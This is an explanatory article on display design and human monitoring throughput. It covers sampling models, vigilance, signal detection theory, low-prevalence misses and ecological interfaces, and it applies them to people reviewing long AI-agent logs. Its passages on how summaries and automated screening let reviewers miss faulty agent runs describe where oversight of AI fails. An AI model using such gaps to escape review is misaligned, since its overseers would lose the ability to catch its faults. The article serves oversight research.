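# Display and visualization designs for raising human monitoring throughput

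## What does a human monitor do, and what limits how much one person can watch?

Monitoring means watching a system, or reading its records, to notice what needs action. Operators do it in power stations, pilots in cockpits, nurses on hospital wards and engineers in network centres. More recently, people have begun to monitor AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The person who monitors is called the monitor, or in some trades the operator or reviewer.

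Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined monitoring since the 1940s, often with attention to the display the person watches. In 1950, Paul Fitts and colleagues published a study of where 40 pilots looked while landing, and designers later used the results to put the most-viewed instruments in the middle of the panel (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018, *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*).

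Monitoring has four parts. Suppose an operator at a water-treatment plant is watching forty readings, and one tank's level reading begins to fall. She has to notice the change, locate the tank, diagnose the cause (a leak, a stuck valve or a broken sensor) and act, perhaps by opening a second valve and sending out a fitter.

A display can help a great deal with noticing and locating a problem, since a flashing symbol at the right place on a plan of the plant does both. It can speed up diagnosis by putting the relevant quantities side by side, in this case the flow into the tank and the flow out. It helps least with acting, because placing the valve control next to the reading doesn't make the valve turn faster or save the fitter the walk. Failures to notice are also the hardest to detect, because an operator who misdiagnoses a problem will usually find out, but one who never noticed it doesn't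 know there is anything to correct.

### Senders's sampling model

John Senders, a psychologist who studied instrument panels, gave an early and influential account of how many readings one person can keep up with. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) set it out in full for NASA in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*. Senders assumed that a person can look at only one instrument at a time, and he borrowed a theorem from communication engineering. If a signal contains no frequency above W cycles per second, its bandwidth, regular readings at a rate of 2W per second are enough to reconstruct it. A person monitoring a pointer with a bandwidth of 0.2 cycles per second must therefore look at it every two and a half seconds.

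Each look also takes time, and Senders supposed that it takes longer the more precisely the monitor must read the dial. If A is the typical size of the pointer's swings and E is the error that the monitor can tolerate, one look lasts K log₂(A/E) + C seconds. K is the time a person needs to take in one bit of information, and C covers the movement of the eyes and the shortest possible look. Halving the tolerable error adds K seconds to every look. The share of the monitor's time that one dial uses up is then

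2W × (K log₂(A/E) + C),

and the shares of all the dials together must not exceed the time available.

Take three dials, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic, and let every look last 0.4 seconds.

| Dial | Bandwidth W (cycles per second) | Looks needed per second (2W) | Seconds of looking per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Fast | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
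| Total | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.72 |

One person can watch the three dials with 28 percent of the time to spare. A fourth dial with a bandwidth of 0.4 would need another 0.8 looks per second, or 0.32 seconds, bringing the total to 1.04 seconds of looking in every second, which is more than one person can do. Senders and his colleagues proposed using this sum to decide whether a panel has room for another instrument. A designer can also make room by making the dials clearer. If each look took 0.3 seconds, all four dials would need only 0.78 seconds of looking in every second.

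Even when the total is below one, the monitor can miss events. The signals vary independently, so two dials will sometimes need checking at the same moment, and one has to wait. Senders and colleagues treated this as a queue, like customers at a single counter. An analyst could in principle use that model to calculate the chance that an event begins and ends while the monitor is looking elsewhere.

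In Senders's first test of the 2W rule on people, as Eisma and colleagues describe it, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. They looked at each dial 0.05 + 2.44W times per second, slightly above the predicted 2W. Later experiments with five high-school students and six dials gave 0.18 + 0.61W. The relationship was still almost perfectly linear but much flatter, so the students looked at the slow dials more often than the rule predicts and at the fast dials less often. For the slowest dial, with a bandwidth of 0.03, the formula gives about 0.20 looks per second, compared with the 0.06 the rule predicts. For the fastest, with a bandwidth of 0.48, it gives 0.47, compared with 0.96.

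The bandwidths in each bank of dials add up to 1.2 cycles per second, so the rule predicts 2.4 looks per second for both. The fitted lines give about 3.1 for the four dials and 1.8 for the six. Senders thought the observers might have forgotten where the slow pointers stood and gone back to check. The observers may also have read a pointer's speed along with its position, in which case W looks per second would be enough. But this second explanation should apply equally to four dials and six, so it doesn't explain the gap between the two experiments.

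Senders and colleagues acknowledged a more basic problem with the model. It assumes that a monitor reconstructs the signal, but they thought most real observers do an easier task, which they called check-reading, in which they only judge whether a pointer is inside its limits. Someone doing this can wait longer to recheck a pointer last seen in the middle of its range than one last seen near a limit. Senders could not find out whether people behave this way, because the equipment of the 1960s could not record eye movements and pointer positions together.

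Eisma and colleagues showed 86 university students seven 90-second videos of six dials with moving pointers, using the same bandwidths as Senders. They tracked the students' eyes while the students pressed the space bar each time a pointer crossed the threshold. The relation between bandwidth and looks was almost the same as Senders had found, with slopes between 0.61 and 0.68 depending on how many videos the students had already watched. But the students did not sample the dials at regular intervals. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away, and they also tended to look at fast-moving pointers. Eisma and colleagues think that people notice such movement in their peripheral vision and then look straight at it.

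The students caught only about half of the crossings, rising from 47.5 percent in the first video they saw to 51.2 percent in the last. These figures don't estimate a skilled operator's performance, because the students had practised for 20 seconds on a single dial, the crossings came about once a second, and a press more than half a second early or late counted as a miss. The differences between dials are more informative. The students did worst on the slowest dial, which had the lightest theoretical load, catching 31 percent of its crossings compared with an average of at least 46 percent on each of the others.

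Layout also affected the slope of the line, which rose to 1.00 when the fast dials sat in the middle of the screen and fell to 0.44 in the arrangement that required the longest eye movements. The difference in crossings caught was smaller, at 52.9 percent for the first layout and 48.1 percent for the second. Senders's formula therefore describes poorly where people look next, but his time budget still limits how much they can watch. Designers can ease that limit by shortening each look, or by making trouble visible before the person looks straight at it.

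### The vigilance decrement

Senders was concerned with people who have too much to look at. Many human monitors instead watch for hours while almost nothing happens, and they still miss things.

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay looking for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, yet they missed more and more of the blips on their screens as a watch went on. In 1943 the Royal Air Force had the psychologist Norman Mackworth study the problem. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built to imitate the radar task. For two hours, an observer watched a plain clock hand move in regular steps and had to report the rare occasions when it jumped a double step. The hand moved once a second and made about 12 double steps per half-hour,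 according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, so more than 99 percent of its movements needed no response.

In Mackworth's experiments, detection fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the watch, according to the US National Research Council's chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Researchers call this fall the vigilance decrement and have since found it in many other tasks. At least half of the final loss usually comes within the first 15 minutes. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that Mackworth reduced or removed the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or feedback on performance, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

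Researchers still disagree about why detection declines over a watch. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from a harmless event, or they may require more evidence before they report one. They may also stop watching for stretches because they are drowsy or thinking about something else. Klein and Feltmate point out that such lapses are hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two causes, since a person who is not watching reports neither real signals nor false ones. A 1995 review of 42 studies found a loss of discrimination in most of the conditions it covered. Several newer analyses cited by Hemmerich and colleagues instead point to caution and lapses of attention. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, conclude that no single theory yet accounts for the whole phenomenon. The cause matters to designers because a sharper picture may help someone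 who can no longer tell signals from harmless events, but it will do little for someone who is not paying attention.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect signals more slowly and less accurately when the harmless events around them come faster, even if the signals make up the same share of the total. A fast flow of harmless events therefore wears monitors down, as does the rarity of real trouble. The evidence on adding more places to watch is less consistent. In one experiment with three displays, detection declined from the first signal onward. Other experiments used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although their observers missed signals throughout.

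### Compression

If looks are limited and harmless events are costly, an obvious remedy is to show people less. Compression is any step that puts less than the full record in front of a person, whether by averaging, ranking, selecting, turning data into sound or summarizing in words. A gauge that shows the hourly mean pressure in a pipe takes one look instead of hundreds. It also hides a two-minute surge that may have cracked the pipe. Something important that is in the record but missing from the display is an omission, and the monitor seldom has a way of knowing that it is there. Designers compress in seven main ways:

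- Process diagrams draw the workings of a system, and some also draw its physical limits, so that a breach is visible as a change of shape.
- Ranked alarms sort warnings by urgency and push the lesser ones down the list or off it.
- Highlighting, also called cueing, marks the items or places that software considers suspicious.
- Sonification turns data into non-speech sound, which leaves the eyes free for other work.
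- Glanceable dashboards reduce the state of a system to a few shapes, colours or numbers for one short look.
- Log overviews lay out a very long record as a map, chart or timeline, from which the reader can open the entries underneath.
- AI-written summaries retell a record in a few sentences or paragraphs.

The last two matter more now that agents work for hours without anyone watching. A run leaves a trajectory, the full record of the agent's reasoning text, tool calls, tool results and messages. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes monitoring an agent while it works from auditing the record afterwards. In both cases, the user has more to check than the final result, because the agent also chooses how to reach it and may change its plan along the way. Passi and Singh argue that agents lose much of their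 practical value if users have to review every action. But a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done.

Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed twelve researchers and research engineers about this work before building a tool for it. Their agents' runs lasted from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. Participants estimated that making sense of a run afterwards took from 30–60 minutes to two hours or more, and one put it at one to three hours. Review time did not shrink in proportion for short runs. One researcher whose runs typically took 5 to 30 minutes reported needing 30 minutes to an hour to review them, longer than the runs themselves.

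A finished record does not change while the reviewer reads it, so the reviewer won't miss something because it happened between looks, as can happen when a pointer crosses a limit and comes back. Senders's constraint still applies over the longer span of a working day. A reviewer who spends two hours on each run can review four in an eight-hour day, however many agents are running.

Those hours also don't ensure that the reviewer finds the fault. One researcher told Suh and colleagues about discovering, only by accident, that the agent had written a sampling limit of 20 into an experiment where it should have been 2,000. Another reported that a single wrong if-statement had invalidated a whole experiment, and caught the error only because the result looked suspicious to someone who knew the field.

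## How is effective monitoring throughput measured?

A reviewer can always get through more logs by reading them less carefully, so researchers have to measure both how fast reviewers work and how well they separate problems from harmless cases. They usually measure the latter with signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s to describe decisions about faint or ambiguous signals.

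### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

A reviewer reads a log and either flags it or passes it. The log is either bad or harmless, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad log | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless log | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of bad logs that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless logs they flag. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who flags every log has a hit rate of 100 percent.

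Signal detection theory assumes that every case gives the monitor some amount of evidence that something is wrong. The amount varies, because harmless cases sometimes look suspicious and bad ones sometimes look ordinary. On a graph, the evidence from harmless cases forms a bell-shaped curve, and the evidence from bad cases forms another curve further to the right. Where the curves overlap, the monitor can't be sure whether a case is harmless or bad, so the monitor picks a level of evidence, called the criterion, and flags every case above it. O'Brien and Feldman's *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks* gives the example of a person listening to the stereo who thinks the telephone may have rung. Someone expecting an important call will set a lower criterion and pick up the telephone on weaker evidence.

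Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Nobody can observe the curves inside a reviewer's head, but the two rates are enough to work out the distance:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who flags 84 percent of the bad logs and 16 percent of the harmless ones has a d′ of 2. One who flags both kinds equally often has a d′ of 0. The same two rates also give the criterion,

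c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)],

which is zero when it lies halfway between the curves, positive when the monitor is reluctant to flag and negative when the monitor flags readily.

In a small test, reviewers often catch every bad case, and both formulas then fail because z(100%) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, uses a standard correction that adds half a case to the hits and one case to the total. A reviewer who catches all ten bad cases then has a hit rate of 10.5/11, or 95 percent.

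If a reviewer with a fixed d′ lowers the criterion, hits and false alarms rise together. Plotting one rate against the other for every possible criterion produces a curve that researchers call the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. These are some points on two such curves:

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate at d′ = 2.0 | False-alarm rate at d′ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 7% |
| 80% | 12% | 26% |
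| 90% | 24% | 41% |
| 95% | 36% | 56% |
| 99% | 63% | 80% |

Telling reviewers to miss fewer harmful logs also makes them flag more harmless ones, because it doesn't improve their ability to tell the two apart (d′). A display that raises d′ from 1.5 to 2.0 lets them keep the same hit rate with fewer false alarms. Even at d′ = 2.0, raising the hit rate from 90 to 99 percent means flagging 63 percent of the harmless logs instead of 24 percent.

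A display can change d′ by changing how much evidence reaches the monitor. O'Brien and Feldman simulated a control task with four gauges. Each gauge's readings averaged 3 when the system was normal and 4 when it was failing, with a standard deviation of 1.54, so one gauge alone gave a d′ of 1/1.54, or 0.65. With independent, equally informative sources, d′ grows with the square root of their number, so someone who used all four gauges perfectly would reach √4 × 0.65 = 1.30. Showing only one gauge would halve the best achievable d′.

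These calculations rest on two assumptions. The simple formula for d′ assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they are not, a reviewer's d′ will seem to change whenever the criterion moves, and a comparison of two displays can be misleading. Researchers can check this by asking reviewers to rate their certainty, say from one to six, which yields several points on the ROC curve instead of one. The theory also assumes that every case either is or is not a signal, as Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*. If an agent deletes a file that it was allowed to delete but should have asked about, the case doesn't fit well in either category. Their fuzzy version lets a case count as a signal to some degree.

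### Why reading speed is not enough

Effective monitoring throughput is the number of items, or hours of system operation, that people correctly dispose of per hour of human attention, with the miss rate under a stated limit. The hours have to include the work that follows a flag. If people read N logs at r per hour, a share p of the logs is bad, and each flag takes k hours to investigate, then

total hours = N/r + k × N × [p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate].

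Suppose a company has 1,000 agent logs, 10 of them bad, and its reviewers must catch 9 of the bad ones. When they read the logs in full, they review 10 an hour with a d′ of 2.0. A summary view lets them review 40 an hour, but the summaries leave things out, so d′ falls to 1.5. Investigating a flagged log takes half an hour and always shows whether the log is bad.

The required hit rate is 90 percent, and z(90%) is 1.28. For full reading, z(false-alarm rate) must be 1.28 − 2.0 = −0.72, so the false-alarm rate is about 24 percent. For the summaries, z(false-alarm rate) must be 1.28 − 1.5 = −0.22, so the false-alarm rate is about 41 percent. The last column of the table shows the results if the summaries were just as fast but did not lower d′.

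| | Full logs, d′ = 2.0 | Summaries, d′ = 1.5 | Summaries, d′ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of reading | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Harmless logs flagged | 234 | 409 | 234 |
| Bad logs flagged | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Hours of investigation | 121.5 | 209 | 121.5 |
| Total hours | about 222 | 234 | about 147 |
| Logs correctly disposed of per hour | 4.5 | 4.3 | 6.8 |

With the lower d′, the summaries save 75 hours of reading but add 87.5 hours of investigation, so total time rises by 12.5 hours even though reading is four times faster. If d′ is preserved, throughput rises by only about half, because most of the remaining time is spent investigating flags. The summaries break even at a d′ of about 1.57, only slightly above the lower value.

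The result also depends on how long each flag takes to investigate. The weaker summaries take less total time than full reading if an investigation takes under about 26 minutes. At six minutes per investigation, they would need 67 hours in total, compared with 124 for full reading. The same summary view can therefore speed up one team and slow down another.

The limit on misses matters just as much. If the reviewers using the weaker summaries kept their false-alarm rate at 24 percent, they would finish in about 146 hours, which would look like a large gain. But their hit rate would be 78 percent, so on average they would miss more than two of the ten bad logs instead of one. This difference would be hard to detect in a study with only ten bad logs, because if a reviewer catches nine of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from about 55 percent to almost 100.

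### Base rates

In the example, even the people who read the full logs spend most of their investigation time on nothing. They flag 243 logs, of which 9 are bad. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged log is really bad:

P(bad, given a flag) = p × hit rate / [p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate].

With one bad log in a hundred, 3.7 percent of the reviewers' flags are right. For the same reviewers at the same criterion, the share would be about 30 percent if one log in ten were bad, and about 0.4 percent if one in a thousand were. For half the flags to be right at a base rate of 1 percent, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9 percent, which takes a d′ of about 3.6. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, note the same problem with automatic warning devices, where only a small share of warnings may be genuine even when the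 detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict.

The base rate also affects where a monitor ought to put the criterion. The best rule is to flag a case when its evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a bad case as from a harmless one, where, in the formula that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives,

β = (share harmless / share bad) × (value at stake in a harmless case / value at stake in a bad case).

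The stakes in a case are the difference in value between handling it correctly and handling it wrongly. If one log in a hundred is bad and the stakes are the same for bad and harmless logs, β is 99. A reviewer with a d′ of 2.0 who followed this rule would catch only about one bad log in ten, which would be the best choice given those stakes. For a 90 percent hit rate to be the best choice, the stakes in a bad log must be about 174 times those in a harmless one. If a false alarm wastes half an hour, catching a bad log has to be worth around 87 hours of work. A company that requires a 90 percent hit rate is implicitly placing about that value on each catch, whether or not it has done the calculation.

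### The low-prevalence effect

People become more reluctant to report a problem when problems are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. The searchers missed 7 percent of targets when a target was present half the time, 16 percent when it was present a tenth of the time, and 30 percent when it was present a hundredth of the time. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

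Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that the overall cancer rate barely changed. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in ordinary work and 12 percent of the same cancers in the later session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

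Detection depends on how rare each kind of target is, as well as on how common targets are overall. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs's analysis of a baggage-screening game. Players found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The same may well be true of agent logs, since even if one log in a hundred is bad, any particular fault will turn up much less often.

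Researchers have disagreed about why people miss rare targets. People might demand more evidence before they report one (a shift in criterion), or they might become worse at seeing it (a loss of sensitivity). Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found in 2009 that people often missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct their answers. This counts against another early explanation, that people press the "absent" key out of habit and would correct themselves if they could.

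The best evidence now suggests that people miss rare targets mainly because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low-prevalence condition and one where targets appeared about half the time. The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare. Sensitivity differed by 0.13, which is compatible with no difference. The size of the criterion shift is less certain than its direction, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the low-prevalence conditions used rates between 2 and 5 percent, whereas many real problems are rarer than 1 percent. Some experiments find a loss of sensitivity. *Influence of being videotaped on the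 prevalence effect during visual search* reports one, but describes it as extremely small compared with the change in criterion.

"A shift in criterion" can cover more than one kind of failure. People may answer "absent" because they gave up before reaching the target or because they looked at it and dismissed it. Wolfe and Van Wert's account has separate thresholds for how long to keep searching and how much evidence it takes to call an item a target. Early quitting can't explain every miss. Collins and Schmidt (2026), in *Long-term memory and visual working memory targets exhibit distinct sensitivity and criterion*, cite evidence that people fail to recognize rare targets even when looking straight at them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, studied continuously changing displays, which are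 closer to a control room than still images are and involve no separate search to abandon. They attributed the low prevalence effect in these displays to the amount of evidence an item needs before it registers as a target.

If the problem is a shift in the criterion, a sharper picture alone will not reverse it, but changing what people expect may. Caruso and colleagues review experiments in which short bursts of searching with many targets and immediate feedback made observers more willing to report targets in the low-prevalence stretches that followed. Feedback has to come at the right time, however. Across the studies in the meta-analysis, feedback after every trial was associated with a larger shift towards caution, probably because nearly all of it confirmed that no target was present. Mackworth, by contrast, had found that feedback helped people on a long watch.

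A display trial in which half the logs are bad will probably overstate the hit rate the same reviewers achieve at work. Their d′ should carry over better. To find out where reviewers set their criterion at work, a researcher has to plant known cases sparingly in the normal flow, much as Evans and colleagues did.

### An automated detector followed by a person

Many human monitors look closely only when software alerts them. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed this arrangement, which they found in automated factories, cockpits and power plant control rooms. They treated the software and the person as two detectors, each with its own noise and criterion. The noise is partly correlated because both detectors observe the same process. Sorkin and Woods showed that the software threshold designers usually choose, which gives the best hit and false-alarm rates for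 the software alone, is not the best one for the software and person together.

In the earlier example, suppose an automated monitor with a d′ of 2.0 screens the 1,000 logs, and people read in full only the ones it flags. At a balanced threshold, the monitor catches 84 percent of the bad logs and wrongly flags 16 percent of the good ones. On average it discards 1.6 of the 10 bad logs before anyone reads them, so the reviewers can't meet the target of nine out of ten on average, however careful they are. If a designer lowers the threshold until the monitor catches 95 percent of the bad logs, it flags about 367 logs. Reviewers with a d′ of 2.0 who catch 95 percent of the bad logs among these will meet the target in about 104 hours (37 reading and 67 investigating), less than half the time full reading takes without the monitor.

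This calculation assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent of the software's. If both make errors on the same logs, the gain shrinks. The lower threshold also gives the reviewers more to read, and if they have only 20 hours for the 367 logs, they will have to hurry and their d′ will probably fall. Sorkin and Woods therefore argued that designers should consider the operator's workload when setting the software's threshold, and that doing so could bring large gains.

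In some conditions the best alert threshold is strict, so that the software raises few false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, interpret Sorkin and Woods as showing that a person working with the software may outperform the person alone only when its false-alarm rate is fairly low. Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments supported a looser threshold. Student pilots did a tracking task while an imperfect alert warned them of approaching aircraft, and they did better on both tasks when the alert produced four false alarms for every miss than when it produced equal numbers of each. I expect no single rule to hold across tasks with such different workloads.

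People also make imperfect use of the software's output. Earlier research suggested that operators shift their criterion toward the software's verdict, but by less than they should, and *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) set out to test this. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes 45 cancers that the second of two readers missed. In 13 cases, AI had correctly flagged the cancer and the second reader dismissed it. In the other 32, both readers missed it, which is consistent with correlated noise, although some of those cancers may have been too faint for any reader.

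### Signal detection in the oversight of AI

Researchers have recently begun to apply signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), successful monitoring requires that the relevant cues be accessible to the overseer and that the overseer then detect them. If a summary leaves out the only sign of a fault, the reviewer's d′ for that fault is zero, and more caution will help only by making the reviewer flag more logs at random.

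*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares decision aids that recommend an answer with aids that help the user weigh hypotheses. Two aids can produce equal performance but leave their users with different decision criteria, and expertise in the subject did not prevent this. In the paper's forensic example, this could mean that two analysts are right equally often, but one tends to accuse the innocent and the other tends to overlook the guilty. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a language-model overseer's accuracy can change because it distinguishes sound work from flawed work better or because it has become more suspicious. Its results are for models, so they don't show how people would respond.

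Accuracy is an especially poor measure when problems are rare. In the example of 1,000 logs, ten of which are bad, a reviewer who flags nothing is right 99 percent of the time. The reviewer who reads everything and catches nine of the ten bad logs is right on only 76.5 percent of first readings.

### What studies measure instead

To measure hits and false alarms, researchers need a set of cases whose true status they know, including enough bad ones for a meaningful count. Many studies rely on measures that are easier to collect. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), the report of an expert seminar, proposes measures that include detection effectiveness, time to resolution, cognitive load, efficiency and cost. Of these, only detection effectiveness directly shows whether people find the problems.

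Response time is a useful measure when operators detect every fault. Otherwise it can make a worse display look better, because a missed fault has no response time. Suppose operators notice five easy faults in 2 seconds each and five hard ones in 10 seconds each, for an average of 6 seconds. On a new display, they notice the easy faults in 3 seconds each and miss the hard ones. The average falls to 3 seconds, so the new display looks twice as fast. Slower responses can also be better. Wickens and Colcombe point out that a pilot who waits before judging whether two aircraft will conflict has more reliable information, so they measured response time and d′ separately.

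Workload ratings, in which people score how demanding a task felt, can reveal strain before it causes errors later in a shift. But work also feels easier when the display has removed the hard cases, or when the person monitoring has stopped looking for them. A low rating is therefore a good sign only if the hit rate has not fallen.

Confidence has a similar weakness. Reviewers seldom learn that a log they passed was bad, and when 99 logs in 100 are harmless, most of their confidence in passing logs is justified. Their average confidence rating therefore gives almost no information about how they handle the harmful log. Confidence becomes informative when researchers collect a rating for each log and compare it with whether the log was harmful, because they can then use the ratings to plot the detection curve, as O'Brien and Feldman describe.

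Designers need to know which display people prefer, because preference shows whether they are likely to use it when they have the choice. In the worked example, though, reviewers could reasonably prefer the weaker summaries, because they would spend 25 hours reading instead of 100. If another team investigated the flags, the reviewers would never see the extra 87.5 hours.

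## Do displays that show how a process works help operators catch faults?

Most control rooms show each sensor's reading separately, as a gauge or a number on a screen, so operators must combine the readings in their heads. This takes time and a good memory of how the plant works.

Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, compare this arrangement to tying a shoe by remote control. The person types commands to two robotic arms and, instead of watching the laces, reads 15 meters that give the coordinates of each arm, each lace and the shoe. The meters show every position, but it would be very hard to tell from them that a lace had snapped.

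Kim Vicente, an engineer, and Jens Rasmussen, a researcher at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, proposed a different approach, ecological interface design, and set out its theory more fully in 1992. The designer works out which constraints a healthy system has to obey, such as conservation of mass, and draws them on the screen so that the operator can see when the system breaks one. The word "ecological" comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who argued that people see directly what their surroundings allow them to do, without first measuring and calculating.

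### Finding a leak

Suppose water flows into a tank at 12 litres a minute and out at 9. The tank holds 500 litres, and an alarm will sound if it falls to 400. Water doesn't disappear, so

change in volume = inflow − outflow,

and the tank must gain 3 litres a minute. Instead it loses 2. Either 5 litres a minute are escaping through a leak, or one of the instruments is wrong.

On an ordinary panel, the operator sees an inflow of 12, an outflow of 9 and a volume close to 500, all normal. To notice the problem, she would have to remember an earlier volume, subtract, and compare the result with the difference between the two flows. If she doesn't, she will find out when the alarm sounds after 50 minutes. A display that puts the expected change next to the actual one shows the discrepancy after five minutes, when the tank holds 490 litres instead of the expected 515. Operators at the Milford Haven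 refinery in Wales had no overview of the mass balance in the hours before the 1994 explosion.

The operator can't tell a leak from a bad sensor using this equation alone. If the true inflow were 7 litres a minute and the meter wrongly read 12, she would see the same figures. She needs a second relation to decide between them. Suppose the pump that feeds this tank also feeds another, whose inflow meter reads 8. If the pump's own meter reads 20, then 12 litres a minute should be entering the first tank, and a leak is the more likely explanation. If the pump's meter reads 15, only 7 are left for the first tank, and she should suspect that tank's inflow meter.

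### The abstraction hierarchy

A real plant has hundreds of such relations, so the designer needs a way to find the ones that matter. Vicente and Rasmussen use the abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same system at five levels. They illustrate it with DURESS, a simulated plant that Vicente built for research, in which two streams of pumps and valves feed two heated tanks. The operator has to keep one tank at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C while meeting outside demand for water from each.

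| Level | What it describes | In DURESS |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Enough water from each tank, at the right temperature |
| Abstract function | The physical laws that the purpose depends on | Mass and energy entering, leaving and stored in each tank |
| Generalized function | Standard processes, whatever equipment performs them | Supplying, heating, storing and removing water |
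| Physical function | The components and their settings | Valves, pumps and heaters |
| Physical form | Where the components are and what they look like | The layout of pipes and tanks |

For each entry in the table, the level above gives its purpose and the level below gives the means of achieving it. The heater supplies heat, which enters the energy balance, and the energy balance determines the temperature. The effects of a fault spread up the same links. A leak in a tank reduces the stored water and heat, disturbing the mass and energy balances and threatening the supply and the temperature. An operator who notices trouble at the top can follow the links down to its cause and ignore unconnected parts of the plant.

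A conventional diagram of pipes and valves shows the bottom two levels and usually the targets at the top, but not the two middle levels. An operator using it can see that a valve is open and that the temperature is wrong, but has to work out the physics that connects them.

Rasmussen also distinguished three ways people control a system, all of which the designer has to support. In skill-based control, people respond directly to what they see, as a driver does when staying in a lane. In rule-based control, they recognize a familiar cue and apply a known procedure. In knowledge-based control, they reason from an understanding of how the system works. This is slow and prone to error, but operators have to rely on it when a fault is new to them. An ecological display should let people handle as much as possible by looking and acting, and give them a correct model to reason with when that isn't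 enough.

The DURESS display shows each tank's mass balance as a funnel. The width of the top bar represents the inflow, the width of the bottom bar represents the outflow, and a line joins their ends. The water level is shown at the side. When the two flows are equal, the line is vertical. With 12 litres coming in and 9 going out, the top bar is a third wider than the bottom one, and the line's slope shows how fast the volume should rise. An operator can see a leak because the slope indicates that the level should be rising while the actual level is falling.

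A second funnel does the same for energy, and a diagonal line between the two funnels connects them to the temperature. The physics behind it is

temperature = energy / (volume × density × specific heat),

where specific heat is the energy needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree. The water level sets the tilt of the diagonal. A line runs across from the energy scale, meets the diagonal and drops to the temperature scale. If an operator lets in more water without adding enough heat, the diagonal tilts and the temperature reading moves down with it.

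Suppose the temperature of the first tank drifts unexpectedly. If the diagonal has moved, the operator should look at the mass balance. If it hasn't, the cause lies in the energy balance, where she can check whether the energy going in or coming out has changed. Incoming energy from the feedwater and the heater is shaded differently, so she can also see which is responsible. A blocked valve is even easier to find, because the pointer shows the valve open while the bar beside it shows no flow.

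### What the experiments found

Vicente and Rasmussen hold that designers should use analysis to justify what a display shows, and experiments only to find the best form for it. But analysis can establish only that the display contains what an operator needs, not that operators will catch more faults with it. Researchers have tested whether they do, using increasingly realistic systems.

St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, used DURESS III, a later version of the simulation, to compare an ecological display with an ordinary one while adding increasing amounts of random error to some sensors. People with the ecological display reached their target states faster at every level of error. That is good evidence of better control, but a person can reach a target quickly without diagnosing anything.

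*Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control* (Jamieson, 2007) compared three sets of displays on an industrial simulator, where professional operators had to watch for, diagnose and respond to several kinds of process event. One group used the plant's existing displays. A second used an ecological display, which showed the physics of the process and was based only on an analysis of the plant. A third used an ecological display that also included information about the operators' tasks. Both ecological groups finished faster than the first group and took fewer control actions, but only the group with task information also diagnosed faults better and earned higher performance scores.

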